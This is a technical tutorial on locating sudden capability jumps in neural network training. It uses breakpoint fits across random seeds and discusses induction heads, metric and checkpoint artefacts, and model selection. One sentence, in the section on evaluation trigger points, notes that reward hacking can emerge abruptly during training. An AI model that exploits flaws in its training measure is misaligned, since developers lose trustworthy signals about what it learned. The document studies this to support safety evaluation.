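# Locating capability jumps in neural network training with breakpoint fits across random seeds

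## What a jump in a training run is, and what a breakpoint fit claims about it

To train a neural network, a program feeds it a batch of examples, computes its error (the loss), and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. Some abilities improve gradually through almost all of the run. Others barely improve for a long time and then jump, meaning that they make a large gain within a small part of the run, whatever the cause. One way to date a jump is segmented regression, which fits straight lines, joined end to end, to the model's scores over the run. The times at which the slope changes are called breakpoints, and they are used to date the jump.

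Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at chosen moments of training. They run a test on each checkpoint and plot the scores against training time to get a learning curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) explains that many statisticians use the term for a plot of performance against the size of the training set, where each point comes from a separately trained model. Here a learning curve is always a plot of a score or loss measured repeatedly during one run.

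Each training run starts from random initial weights and sees the examples in a random order. A single number, the random seed, fixes both. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds are replicates, like two dishes of the same fungus, and they follow similar but not identical curves.

### The induction head

The best-known jump in a language model concerns a component called an induction head. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next one. An attention head is a part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared before, then at the next "Mrs" the head raises the probability of "Dursley". An induction head relies on a second attention head in an earlier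 layer, which adds to each token information about the token before it, so a standard model with only one layer cannot form one.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training and measured how much each gained from having more preceding text. The score is the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. It stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve, which averages over everything the model does, showed a visible bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads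 and did not show the gain.

However, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" when a passage had twice followed "Mrs" with "Dursley" and then introduced "Mrs Potter". A jump in one score can coincide with worse performance on another, which is a reason to state which curve a breakpoint belongs to.

### What joined line segments can represent

Three shapes come up again and again in learning curves. A step in level is an instantaneous move from one value to another. In a change of slope the curve stays continuous but turns a corner. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the score hardly changes. The segmented model with K breakpoints is

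f(t) = a + b·t + d₁·max(0, t − τ₁) + … + d_K·max(0, t − τ_K),

where t is training time, a and b give the first line, τ_k is the k-th breakpoint and d_k is the amount by which the slope changes there. Each term is zero until its breakpoint and then grows from zero, so the pieces always meet.

This formula describes changes of slope, including plateaus, which are segments with a slope close to zero. Because the line is continuous, it can only approximate a step in level, using two breakpoints close together with a steep segment between them. The induction-head score has roughly this form: it stays at 0.15 until 2.5 billion tokens, rises to 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stays level. With t in billions of tokens, the equation is 0.15 + 0.1·max(0, t − 2.5) − 0.1·max(0, t − 5). A jump between two plateaus therefore takes two breakpoints, one for its start and one for its end. *Statistical methods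 for estimating ecological breakpoints and prediction intervals* (2017) describes ecologists' use of the same approach for S-shaped responses to environmental stress. The moment of fastest gain lies somewhere between the two breakpoints, so an analyst who wants a single emergence time has to choose which point to use. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) use the first breakpoint in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*.

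The spacing of checkpoints limits what a breakpoint fit can show about a jump. Suppose a score is flat up to one checkpoint and flat again, at a higher level, from the next. Any two breakpoints placed between those checkpoints then give the same fitted value at every measured point, so we cannot tell an instantaneous step from a ramp that fills the whole gap. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, and they note that two events coinciding is weaker evidence at that resolution.

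### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Researchers often call a jump a phase transition, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In its loosest sense, "phase transition" means a steep stretch of a curve. Aoyama and colleagues state that they use it interchangeably with "emergence" and "phase change". In this sense every jump is a phase transition, and the term implies nothing about why the jump happened.

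A stricter usage requires the mechanism inside the model to change, so that the network solves the task in a different way after the transition. Olsson and colleagues use "phase change" in this sense. They link the bump in the loss to the formation of particular heads and tentatively compare it to ice melting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) strengthens the link in a smaller model, a transformer summarised by 19 numbers that were tracked during training. Three of these numbers, which together amount to an induction head, drove the drop in loss, and a model in which only those three could vary learned in much the same way.

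Theorists further divide the mechanism sense into dynamical and Bayesian transitions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that compresses six features into two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. Its typical solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. In a dynamical transition, the network stays near one arrangement during training, which appears as a plateau in the loss, and then moves to another. A Bayesian transition is a change in the posterior, the probability distribution over the network's weights given n examples. It occurs when increasing n moves most of that probability from one arrangement to another, and it involves no training run.

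The Bayesian kind has a compact explanation. Each arrangement carries a cost of approximately

n·L + λ·log n + c,

where L is its loss, λ measures its complexity and c is roughly constant. The arrangement with the lowest cost holds most of the probability. Because n grows faster than log n, simple arrangements with a high loss win when data are scarce, and complex ones with a low loss win later. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a complexity of 7; the hexagon has 0.0482 and 8.5. The formula puts the switch from one to the other near n = 600, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior they found it between 600 and 700. Yet they never saw an ordinary training run go from pentagon to hexagon. They conclude that neither kind of transition need accompany the other. They do conjecture that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian one behind it, though for two of the transitions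 they observed their analysis was inconclusive.

A learning curve plotted against training time can show only dynamical phase transitions. Bayesian methods for fitting breakpoints also produce a posterior, but it is a distribution over the number and position of the breakpoints, given the measured scores, and is unrelated to the posterior over weights. A high posterior probability of a breakpoint is therefore not evidence of a Bayesian phase transition.

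The physicist's meaning is the strictest. It requires an order parameter: a statistic that is near zero in one regime and large in the other, as the magnetisation of iron is above and below its critical temperature. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, insists that a transition is "not merely a steep curve", because the change in the order parameter has to become sharp in some limit, usually that of an ever larger system. Strictly, no finite system has a phase transition at all. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the standard reason: a transition is a point where the free energy, the quantity that determines which state a system settles in, stops being a smooth function, and in a finite system it never does. So the claim concerns a sequence of systems of growing size, and one model's learning curve cannot establish it, however steep. (Testing for such sharpening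 takes models of several sizes.)

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, have carried out this programme for the first half of the induction head, the part that copies from the previous token. They use two order parameters, one for attention spread evenly over the whole passage and one for attention fixed on the token to be copied. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the copying parameter leaps at about 300 training sequences. That is a first-order transition, in which the system switches abruptly between two competing states. With linear attention, a simplified variant, even attention grows continuously from zero in a second-order transition, and copying then takes over gradually. Physicists call such a gradual change a crossover, and it is no transition at all. (The horizontal axis is the amount of training data, so these are learning curves in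 Viering and Loog's sense.)

In the linear case, the loss falls quickly, flattens, and then falls again more slowly. A segmented fit would put breakpoints around both declines, but only the first is a phase transition. Locating the breakpoints more precisely would not help distinguish the two. Lavie and colleagues point out that a crossover can have just as well-defined a timescale as a true transition.

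A breakpoint fit takes a list of times and scores and returns a list of times and slopes, so it is direct evidence only for a jump in the loosest of the three senses. A curve could also bend because of a scheduled change in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or because a pass-or-fail test is applied to a skill that improves smoothly. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled learning-rate change fell in their window. Nor does a flat segment show that the model has stopped changing internally. After the jump, the in-context score stayed near 0.4 while the loss at the 50th token kept falling, so keeping the score constant may well have required new mechanisms. The fit does give a date for the change, which researchers can use to choose which checkpoints to examine.

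### Two questions, and who needs the answers

Fits across seeds can address the two remaining questions of where the jump is and whether it is real. The location should be given as a time with an uncertainty and, since replicates may jump at different times, with the spread between runs. To count as real, the jump must show a bend that exceeds the scatter in the scores, recurs under other seeds, and is more than the corner that fitting straight lines always produces in a smooth curve.

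The answers matter to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because they cannot test all the time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, asks signatories to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers may define these by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, but must justify the choice. Sudden jumps make that choice hard. In large models the induction-head window covers perhaps one or two per cent of training, near the start. An evaluator who tested after every tenth of the run would find the copying ability complete at the first test and would have no measurements from the period when it formed. Copying text is harmless, but Olsson and colleagues note that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the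 measure it is trained on, can appear just as abruptly.

Whether a jump has warning signs seems to depend on the ability being learned. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition has no precursor, so monitoring observable quantities could not predict it. Their result is for a single attention layer on an artificial task. Zhao describes the opposite in networks learning modular addition (clock arithmetic), where internal measurements improve steadily long before test accuracy changes.

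In either case, a breakpoint fit needs scores from after the jump, so it can't warn of that jump in advance. An evaluator can use it to plan the next run. If ten replicates of a comparable model all jump within a narrow band of training, a test placed just after that band will probably catch the new ability early. If the jumps are scattered over half of training, the evaluator has to test repeatedly instead of at a single point.

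## Choosing the metric, the time axis, the checkpoints and the number of seeds

Before fitting any lines, an analyst has to decide how to score the model, how to measure training time, when to save checkpoints and how many seeds to run. Each decision can create a false breakpoint or hide a real change in training.

### The metric

Suppose a task has ten-token answers, and a model's chance p of getting each token right rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps. That line has no breakpoint. If the score counts an answer only when all ten tokens are right (exact match), and errors on different tokens are independent, the score is p¹⁰.

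| Step | p | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 70,000 | 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 90,000 | 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 95,000 | 0.95 | 0.599 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, so the score rises about 500 times faster at the end of the run than at the halfway point. A least-squares fit with one breakpoint places that breakpoint near step 82,000, although the model did not change abruptly there. For the same model, the fit places the breakpoint at step 50,000 with two-token answers and at about step 90,000 with twenty-token answers.

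In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument against claims that some abilities are absent in small models and rise sharply as models get larger. They found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks when the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sharp rise became gradual. Token errors are not independent, as they acknowledge, but the measured curves had the shape that the formula predicts.

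Exact match can reach a given level much later than accuracy on a single part does. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers answers with k parts, where the error rate on each part falls in proportion to scale^(−α), with scale being the size of the model. Exact match then needs a scale k^(1/α) times larger than a single part needs to reach the same level. The same algebra applies to training steps. If the error rate on each part falls as one over the square root of the step number, a ten-part answer needs 100 times as many steps as a one-part answer.

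Later work has limited the argument's scope. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that runs separated into successes and failures even under a continuous loss. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that the overall loss can be predicted before training, but phase transitions prevent similar extrapolation for individual capabilities.

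Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about training curves in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tracked the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, a metric with no threshold. It stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. However, probability can make steady improvement look sudden. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 8 nats to 0, the probability stays below 0.02 for the first half of the run and makes 63% of its gain in the last eighth.

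A smooth, nonlinear rescaling of the score preserves a true corner in a curve, provided the rescaling is not flat at that point. But it bends the straight stretches on either side, so a piecewise-linear fit needs extra breakpoints to approximate them. It is therefore worth fitting the same outputs under at least two metrics, one of them a loss. A breakpoint that appears only under exact match marks when the model crossed a threshold. This may be useful to an evaluator who wants to know when a model can complete a whole task, but it is weak evidence of a sudden change in learning.

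For example, Aoyama and colleagues measured induction ability in four ways in a real training run. All four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, but the rise in accuracy came slightly after the other three changes. Accuracy does not change when the correct token rises from 50,257th to second place in the model's ranking.

Averaging, by contrast, can hide jumps. If a thousand test items each jump at a different point in training, their mean rises gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the smooth total loss conceals frequent breakthroughs on subsets of the data. Baherwani and colleagues scored prompts individually in their main analysis because the timing varied slightly between prompts.

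### The time axis

A score equal to t/100,000, where t is the training step, has a constant slope when plotted against t. Plotted against x = log₁₀ t, the same score is 10^(x − 5), an exponential curve. The score is 0.01 at step 1,000, 0.1 at step 10,000 and 1 at step 100,000. These steps are equally spaced on a log axis, so the curve looks nearly flat for most of the plot and then turns upward near step 10,000.

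A fit with one breakpoint also finds a knee, but its location depends on where the plot ends. With checkpoints evenly spaced in log steps from 1 to 100,000, least squares puts the breakpoint at about step 16,000. If the metric has no ceiling and keeps rising at the same rate until step 1,000,000, the breakpoint moves to about step 150,000.

A score that gains a fixed amount each time the number of training steps doubles is straight on a log axis but bends sharply early on a linear one. A real corner at step τ stays at log τ when the axis changes from linear to log, but the straight lines that meet there become curves, so the number and positions of the fitted breakpoints can change. The analyst should choose the axis before looking for breakpoints, and say so if a breakpoint appears on only one of the two axes.

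If every step uses the same number of tokens, switching the time axis from steps to tokens only rescales it within a run. The choice matters when runs differ in batch size, the number of text passages per step. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of steps before induction heads form falls as batch size to the power 0.37, while the number of tokens rises as batch size to the power 0.63. Quadrupling the batch size therefore divides the number of steps before the transition by 1.7 and multiplies the number of tokens by 2.4, so the order in which two runs transition can depend on the axis.

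Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear time axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on five seeds to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and called a word correct if it occurred in the training text. They then counted the correct words in successive windows of 21 words and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which they would follow if correct words were scattered at random.

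Between steps 230 and 250, the counts departed sharply from the Poisson pattern. Over the same steps, the average length of a correct word rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong plotted these measures against raw training time, so a log axis cannot be the cause of the abrupt changes.

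Hong and Hong's main statistics all depend on a score that counts a word as correct only if every letter is right. Steady improvement in spelling could therefore look like a jump, with longer words appearing late and fast, much as in the p¹⁰ example. Hong and Hong argue that their statistics escape the objection raised by Schaeffer and colleagues because they are continuous, but the underlying word score is still all-or-nothing. The paper also dates the transition inconsistently. The summary of results gives steps 230 to 250, the discussion of word frequencies gives step 350, and a caption describes step 300 as still approaching the transition. Hong and Hong report no breakpoint fit, which would have given an interval for the date.

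### The checkpoints

When a score jumps between two checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues date the jump to the midpoint of the gap. If the gap is Δ steps long and the jump is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, the midpoint has a standard error of Δ/√12, or about 290 steps for a gap of 1,000. Two seeds given the same date may have jumped almost 1,000 steps apart.

Baherwani and colleagues worked with Pythia, a suite of openly released language models. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, then at every power of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so the induction-head window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400. Only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it. A fit to these data can show that something changed in that window, but it can show little about the shape of the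 change.

Other releases have fewer checkpoints at the start. Aoyama and colleagues did not use the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) because the earliest checkpoint after the start already had 4 billion tokens of training, probably too late to catch the transition. A curve that begins after a jump shows only a plateau, so finding no breakpoint in it is not evidence that the jump never happened. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* has denser checkpoints for one model, with one every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps. They are still about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so again only one lies within the window.

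Checkpoint spacing often changes during a run. For their own models, Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. This is an efficient design when no one knows in advance when the jump will come. But an emergence time near 150 million tokens is ten times less precise than one near 15 million, and a comparison between the two should allow for that.

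Uneven spacing becomes a serious problem if the fit uses the checkpoint's place in the list (first, second, third) instead of its training step. If a score rises by the same amount at every step and is plotted against the position of each Pythia checkpoint, the first eleven points, which cover 512 steps, lie almost flat. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the score then climbs in a straight line. The saving schedule alone therefore produces a clear corner near step 1,000, right beside the window in which induction heads form.

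*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how this can affect a published date. The index measures how abruptly a simple classifier's accuracy rises from one layer of a model to the next. Rahbar computed it at 19 Pythia checkpoints, most of them at powers of two, and ran PELT, a standard algorithm for detecting changes in a sequence. For the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a change at step 256, after which the average index was 67% higher.

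In its usual form, PELT takes an ordered list and ignores the time between entries. Step 256 is the tenth of the 19 entries, in the middle of the list, where a search for a single change has the most data on both sides, although it is less than 0.2% of the way through training. A change found there may be real, but a list with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps could not have placed it at step 256, and the neighbouring entries at steps 128 and 512 leave its date uncertain by a factor of two either way. For line fits, the analyst can correct the spacing problem by supplying the actual training time of each checkpoint. For change-point searches, the analyst can repeat the search on a differently spaced subset of checkpoints.

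Researchers also don't always score every checkpoint they save. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained extra seeds of the Pythia models, evaluated downstream tasks only every 10,000 steps from step 3,000 onwards to save compute. A curve of those scores has a tenth of the resolution that the saved checkpoints would allow.

### Smoothing and learning-rate schedules

The fit should use the raw scores. People often smooth a learning curve before they plot it, by replacing each score with the average of its neighbours, but this blurs the timing of a jump. Suppose checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the score jumps between steps 10,000 and 11,000. A centred average of five checkpoints turns the jump into a ramp from 8,000 to 13,000, so the first breakpoint comes 2,000 steps too early. An average over the latest five checkpoints gives a ramp from 10,000 to 15,000.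 Smoothing also makes the errors at neighbouring checkpoints more alike, which makes the curve look more certain than it is. Averaging is sensible for estimating a final score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging over checkpoints consistently improved predictions of how large models would perform.

The learning rate usually follows a schedule. In the Pythia models, it rose from near zero during a warm-up and then declined gradually along a cosine curve. Warm-up makes progress slow at first and then faster. If a schedule cuts the rate abruptly, the loss often drops at once because smaller adjustments let the weights settle, and then it flattens. A segmented fit will mark that drop with breakpoints. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually, which adds a bend to the loss curve that stretches over most of the run.

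Running more seeds does not reveal that a breakpoint is an artefact of the learning-rate schedule. Every run uses the same schedule, so the breakpoint recurs at the same step and looks reproducible. The analyst should plot the schedule under the learning curve and, where a breakpoint coincides with a change in the schedule, train a run with that change at a different step to see whether the breakpoint moves too.

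### Evaluation noise

A score computed from a finite test has an error even if the model never changes. If the model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points for 100 test items, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. The error is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%, so the scores tend to be noisiest in the middle of a jump. Fitting a model with equal scatter throughout misrepresents this noise.

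*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two kinds of error that the formula covers. Prediction noise arises when a model samples its answers at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Researchers normally put the same questions to every checkpoint and seed, so data noise shifts all the curves together and does not appear as scatter.

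If a model always gets the same 50 items right on a 100-item test, repeating the test returns exactly 50% every time, even though the binomial formula gives a standard error of 5 points. The formula is therefore an upper limit on the scatter that repeated testing would add to a learning curve. It is still the right measure of how well the test represents the wider skill.

Small tests also create false plateaus. In the ten-token example, exact match at the halfway point is 0.001. A test with 100 items would give a score of zero about 90% of the time, so the curve would appear to stay at zero until much later. With 10,000 items, about ten answers would be right and the slow rise would start to show. Schaeffer and colleagues added more test problems for GPT-3 models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic, and found that every model scored above chance.

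Scores also vary because the weights change during training. Heineman and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints. Part of this variation can persist from one checkpoint to the next, and the binomial formula does not account for any of it.

Variation between seeds is a separate source of noise, and adding test items does not reduce it. Suppose ten seeds average 50% on the same 1,000-item test at the same checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Evaluation noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. Because variances add, differences between seeds must contribute a standard deviation of at least √(4² − 1.6²), or about 3.7 points.

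To compare these sources, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that were noisy across either set were also noisy across the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Scatter late in one run can therefore indicate which benchmarks are unstable without training more models. It can't show how much the timing of a jump varies between runs, because the jump has already happened by then.

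### The number of seeds

Three seeds are enough to show that a jump was not peculiar to one run. Aoyama and colleagues trained most of their configurations once and repeated six of them with two more seeds, and the emergence times agreed closely. However, three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If emergence times follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With ten seeds, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, and with 200 it is within about 10% of that value.

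Unusual runs are easy to miss with few seeds. If one run in ten behaves differently from the rest, the chance of seeing no such run is 73% with three seeds and 35% with ten. van der Wal and colleagues used ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found two outliers among the 50 runs. Both had sudden spikes in the loss, and they were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Anyone who had trained that model with only seeds 0, 1 and 2 would have concluded that it always trains smoothly.

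The ten seeds also differed in their answers to individual questions, which average accuracy does not show. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on these answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two runs can have similar accuracy curves but get different questions right, so breakpoints may agree better across seeds for a whole test than for its individual questions.

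Estimating the shape of the distribution takes hundreds of runs. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition and counting from hundreds of seeds, and they point out that one run, or the mean of a few, is likely to land near the most common outcome. This was not feasible for larger models, so they took a pretrained model, randomised its last layers and continued training, 80 times for each setting. This is a useful way to save compute, but the runs share most of their training history, so they can't be used to determine when a jump early in pretraining would have occurred under another seed.

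Training runs can differ even when they start from the same weights. The early OLMo 2 checkpoints come from a rerun that began with the original model's initial weights, and Ai2 warns that the rerun is not identical to the original because the training environment is not deterministic.

With a fixed budget, you have to choose between more seeds and finer checkpoints. If emergence times have a standard deviation of 2,000 steps between seeds and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, placing each jump at the midpoint of its gap adds an error with a standard deviation of about 290 steps. The total standard deviation of a measured emergence time is then √(2,000² + 290²), or about 2,020 steps. Halving the gap between checkpoints lowers it only to about 2,005, whereas doubling the number of seeds cuts the standard error of the average emergence time by 29%. But if every seed jumps within the same gap,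 they all get the same midpoint, and only finer checkpoints can improve the estimate.

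## Fitting a segmented line to one run

The simplest breakpoint analysis fits the segmented line to a single run by least squares. As before, a and b give the first segment, and each breakpoint τ adds a term d·max(0, t − τ). Statisticians call max(0, t − τ) a hinge because it is flat up to τ and then rises at a constant slope.

### The least-squares search

If the breakpoints are known, each hinge is a fixed column of numbers, and ordinary linear regression gives the values of a, b and the d's that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared gaps between scores and line. Finding the breakpoints is harder because the RSS can have several local minima as they move, and a method that only reduces the RSS at each step may stop at the wrong one. The safe procedure is to try every combination of candidate positions, solve a linear regression for each, and keep the combination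 with the lowest RSS.

Take a score that stays at 0.02 until step 4,000, climbs in a straight line to 0.90 at step 6,000, and then stays there. Suppose there are 50 checkpoints, one every 200 steps up to step 10,000. With t in thousands of steps, the climb has a slope of 0.88/2 = 0.44, so the curve is

f(t) = 0.02 + 0.44·max(0, t − 4) − 0.44·max(0, t − 6).

The candidate breakpoints are the 48 checkpoints between the first and the last, which gives 1,128 possible pairs. Without noise, only the pair (4,000, 6,000) has an RSS of zero. Noise may shift the best breakpoints to positions between checkpoints, which the analyst can estimate by finding where the fitted lines on either side of each breakpoint cross.

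The same search with only one breakpoint puts it near step 7,600, far from both corners. The best-fitting line climbs steadily from the start of the run and levels off late. A breakpoint's position therefore means little if the number of breakpoints is wrong.

Trying every combination soon becomes slow, with 17,296 regressions for three breakpoints and 194,580 for four. The R package *cpop* (Fearnhead and Grose, 2022) finds the best fit without trying them all. It moves along the curve from left to right and stores, for each possible breakpoint, the best fit up to that point for each height the line could have there. The height matters because the next segment has to start where the last one ended. The package accepts unevenly spaced checkpoints and scores with unequal noise, both common in training runs. It can also enforce a minimum segment length, which prevents it from fitting a segment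 to only one or two stray points.

### Choosing the number of breakpoints

Adding a breakpoint never increases the lowest achievable RSS, so the RSS alone would always favour more of them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln n,

where n is the number of checkpoints and p the number of parameters. The fit with the lowest BIC wins. Each breakpoint adds two parameters, its position and its change of slope. With 50 checkpoints it therefore costs 2 ln 50 = 7.8, and the BIC improves only if the RSS falls by a factor of at least e^(7.8/50), a drop of about 14.5%. With 30 checkpoints the required drop is 20%, and with Pythia's 154 it is 6%.

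Suppose the scores in the worked example scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. Typical values are then:

| Breakpoints | Parameters | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.375 | −171.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.098 | −175.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.040 | −333.6 |

A third breakpoint would be justified only if it brought the RSS below 0.034. The table also shows a risk in adding breakpoints one at a time. The first lowers the RSS by only 20%, barely enough to justify including it, whereas the second lowers it by 96%. If the scores had been somewhat noisier, an analyst who stopped as soon as an added breakpoint didn't improve the fit enough would have chosen a straight line. It is safer to fit every number of breakpoints up to some maximum and compare all the fits.

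Fearnhead and Grose reach the same penalty in a different way. Their method minimises the RSS divided by the noise variance, plus a fixed penalty for each breakpoint. They recommend a penalty of 2 ln n when the noise is independent, roughly normal and of known variance. They warn that these conditions often fail and that noise which persists between checkpoints calls for a larger penalty, and they advise comparing the fits over a range of penalties. In the worked example, the two-breakpoint fit would still be selected under a penalty many times larger, so it deserves much more trust than a breakpoint that disappears when the penalty rises from 8 to 12.

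The penalty should depend on the number of breakpoints, not their sharpness. Trend filtering, a popular alternative, penalizes the total change in slope, so splitting one corner into several smaller bends in the same direction does not increase the penalty. Fearnhead and Grose show that trend filtering therefore finds too many breakpoints, or flattens the curve if the penalty is high enough to prevent that.

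Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, applied hinges and BIC to curves from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. Their horizontal axis is the number of labelled examples. They fitted several measures of the learning process separately and accepted a transition only where at least two of them bent at about the same place and a different measure became the largest. Someone analysing a training run could likewise require two scores to bend at about the same point.

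BIC ranks only the models the analyst supplies. If they all consist of straight lines, a low BIC cannot show that a straight-line model is better than a smooth curve. BIC also does not give a probability for each number of breakpoints, whereas a Bayesian analysis does.

### Why an ordinary significance test fails

The p-value for a bend depends on how the analyst chose its position. If the position was fixed before anyone saw the data, the analyst estimates the change of slope there and divides it by its standard error to get Z. When the true curve is straight, Z follows a standard normal distribution and lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. If the analyst instead searches for the position with the largest |Z|, that value is the maximum of many correlated statistics and exceeds 1.96 much more often.

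Counting the position as one more parameter in the test does not solve this, because the usual theory assumes that every parameter has a true value even when the simpler model is correct. If the slope does not change, the breakpoint can sit anywhere without altering the line, so it has no true value. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after a 1987 paper by Davies. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) explain in *Detecting A Single Change-point* that the maximum does not follow the usual chi-squared distribution even in the limit of infinitely many observations.

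Fang and Siegmund (2021), in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals*, give a bound on the false-positive rate that allows for the search. For a single bend in a straight line with independent noise of known size, it reduces to

P(max |Z| > z) ≤ 2·[0.69·φ(z)·ln((1 − q)/q) + 1 − Φ(z)],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and q is the share of the curve left out of the search at each end. With q = 0.1, a threshold of 1.96 allows a false-positive rate of up to 23%. Keeping the rate to 5% takes a threshold of 2.60. The BIC penalty for 50 checkpoints corresponds to a threshold of √7.8, or 2.80, and a rate of about 3%, so under these conditions BIC is slightly stricter than a correct 5% test.

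Davies's own test takes the largest statistic over a list of candidate positions and bounds its p-value in a similar way. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III. A Statistical Study of Non-Linearity* (2016) describes a typical use, testing whether the relation between the pulsation period and brightness of certain stars changes slope at a period of ten days. The astronomers first fitted a segmented line and then applied the Davies test to the difference between the two slopes.

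Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend simulation as the simplest general solution. To test one breakpoint against none, the analyst fits a straight line, generates thousands of artificial curves from that line plus noise, and runs the full breakpoint search on each. The p-value is the share of artificial curves for which adding a breakpoint improves the fit at least as much as it does for the real curve. This works for any checkpoint spacing and any minimum segment length if the simulated noise resembles the real noise.

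In the worked example, the score rises by 29 times the noise, so the jump is clear without a p-value. The correction matters for marginal bends, such as a possible third breakpoint on the upper plateau. Searching for breakpoints also exaggerates weak effects. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a shift in the mean of half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 observations. Their test detected it about half the time, and the estimated shift was on average 62% too large.

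### An interval for the position

To get a confidence interval for the breakpoint, the analyst fixes it at each possible position in turn, refits everything else, and keeps the positions where the fit is nearly as good as the best one. Fang and Siegmund argue that the usual chi-squared cut-off works here because the breakpoint has a true position once a change of slope exists. For a 95% interval with 50 checkpoints, the analyst keeps every position whose residual sum of squares is within 8% of the minimum, since e^(3.84/50) = 1.08.

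In the worked example, this gives an interval for the first breakpoint of about 110 steps on either side of step 4,000. This margin can be smaller than the 200-step gap between checkpoints because nine checkpoints fall on the climb and determine its slope.

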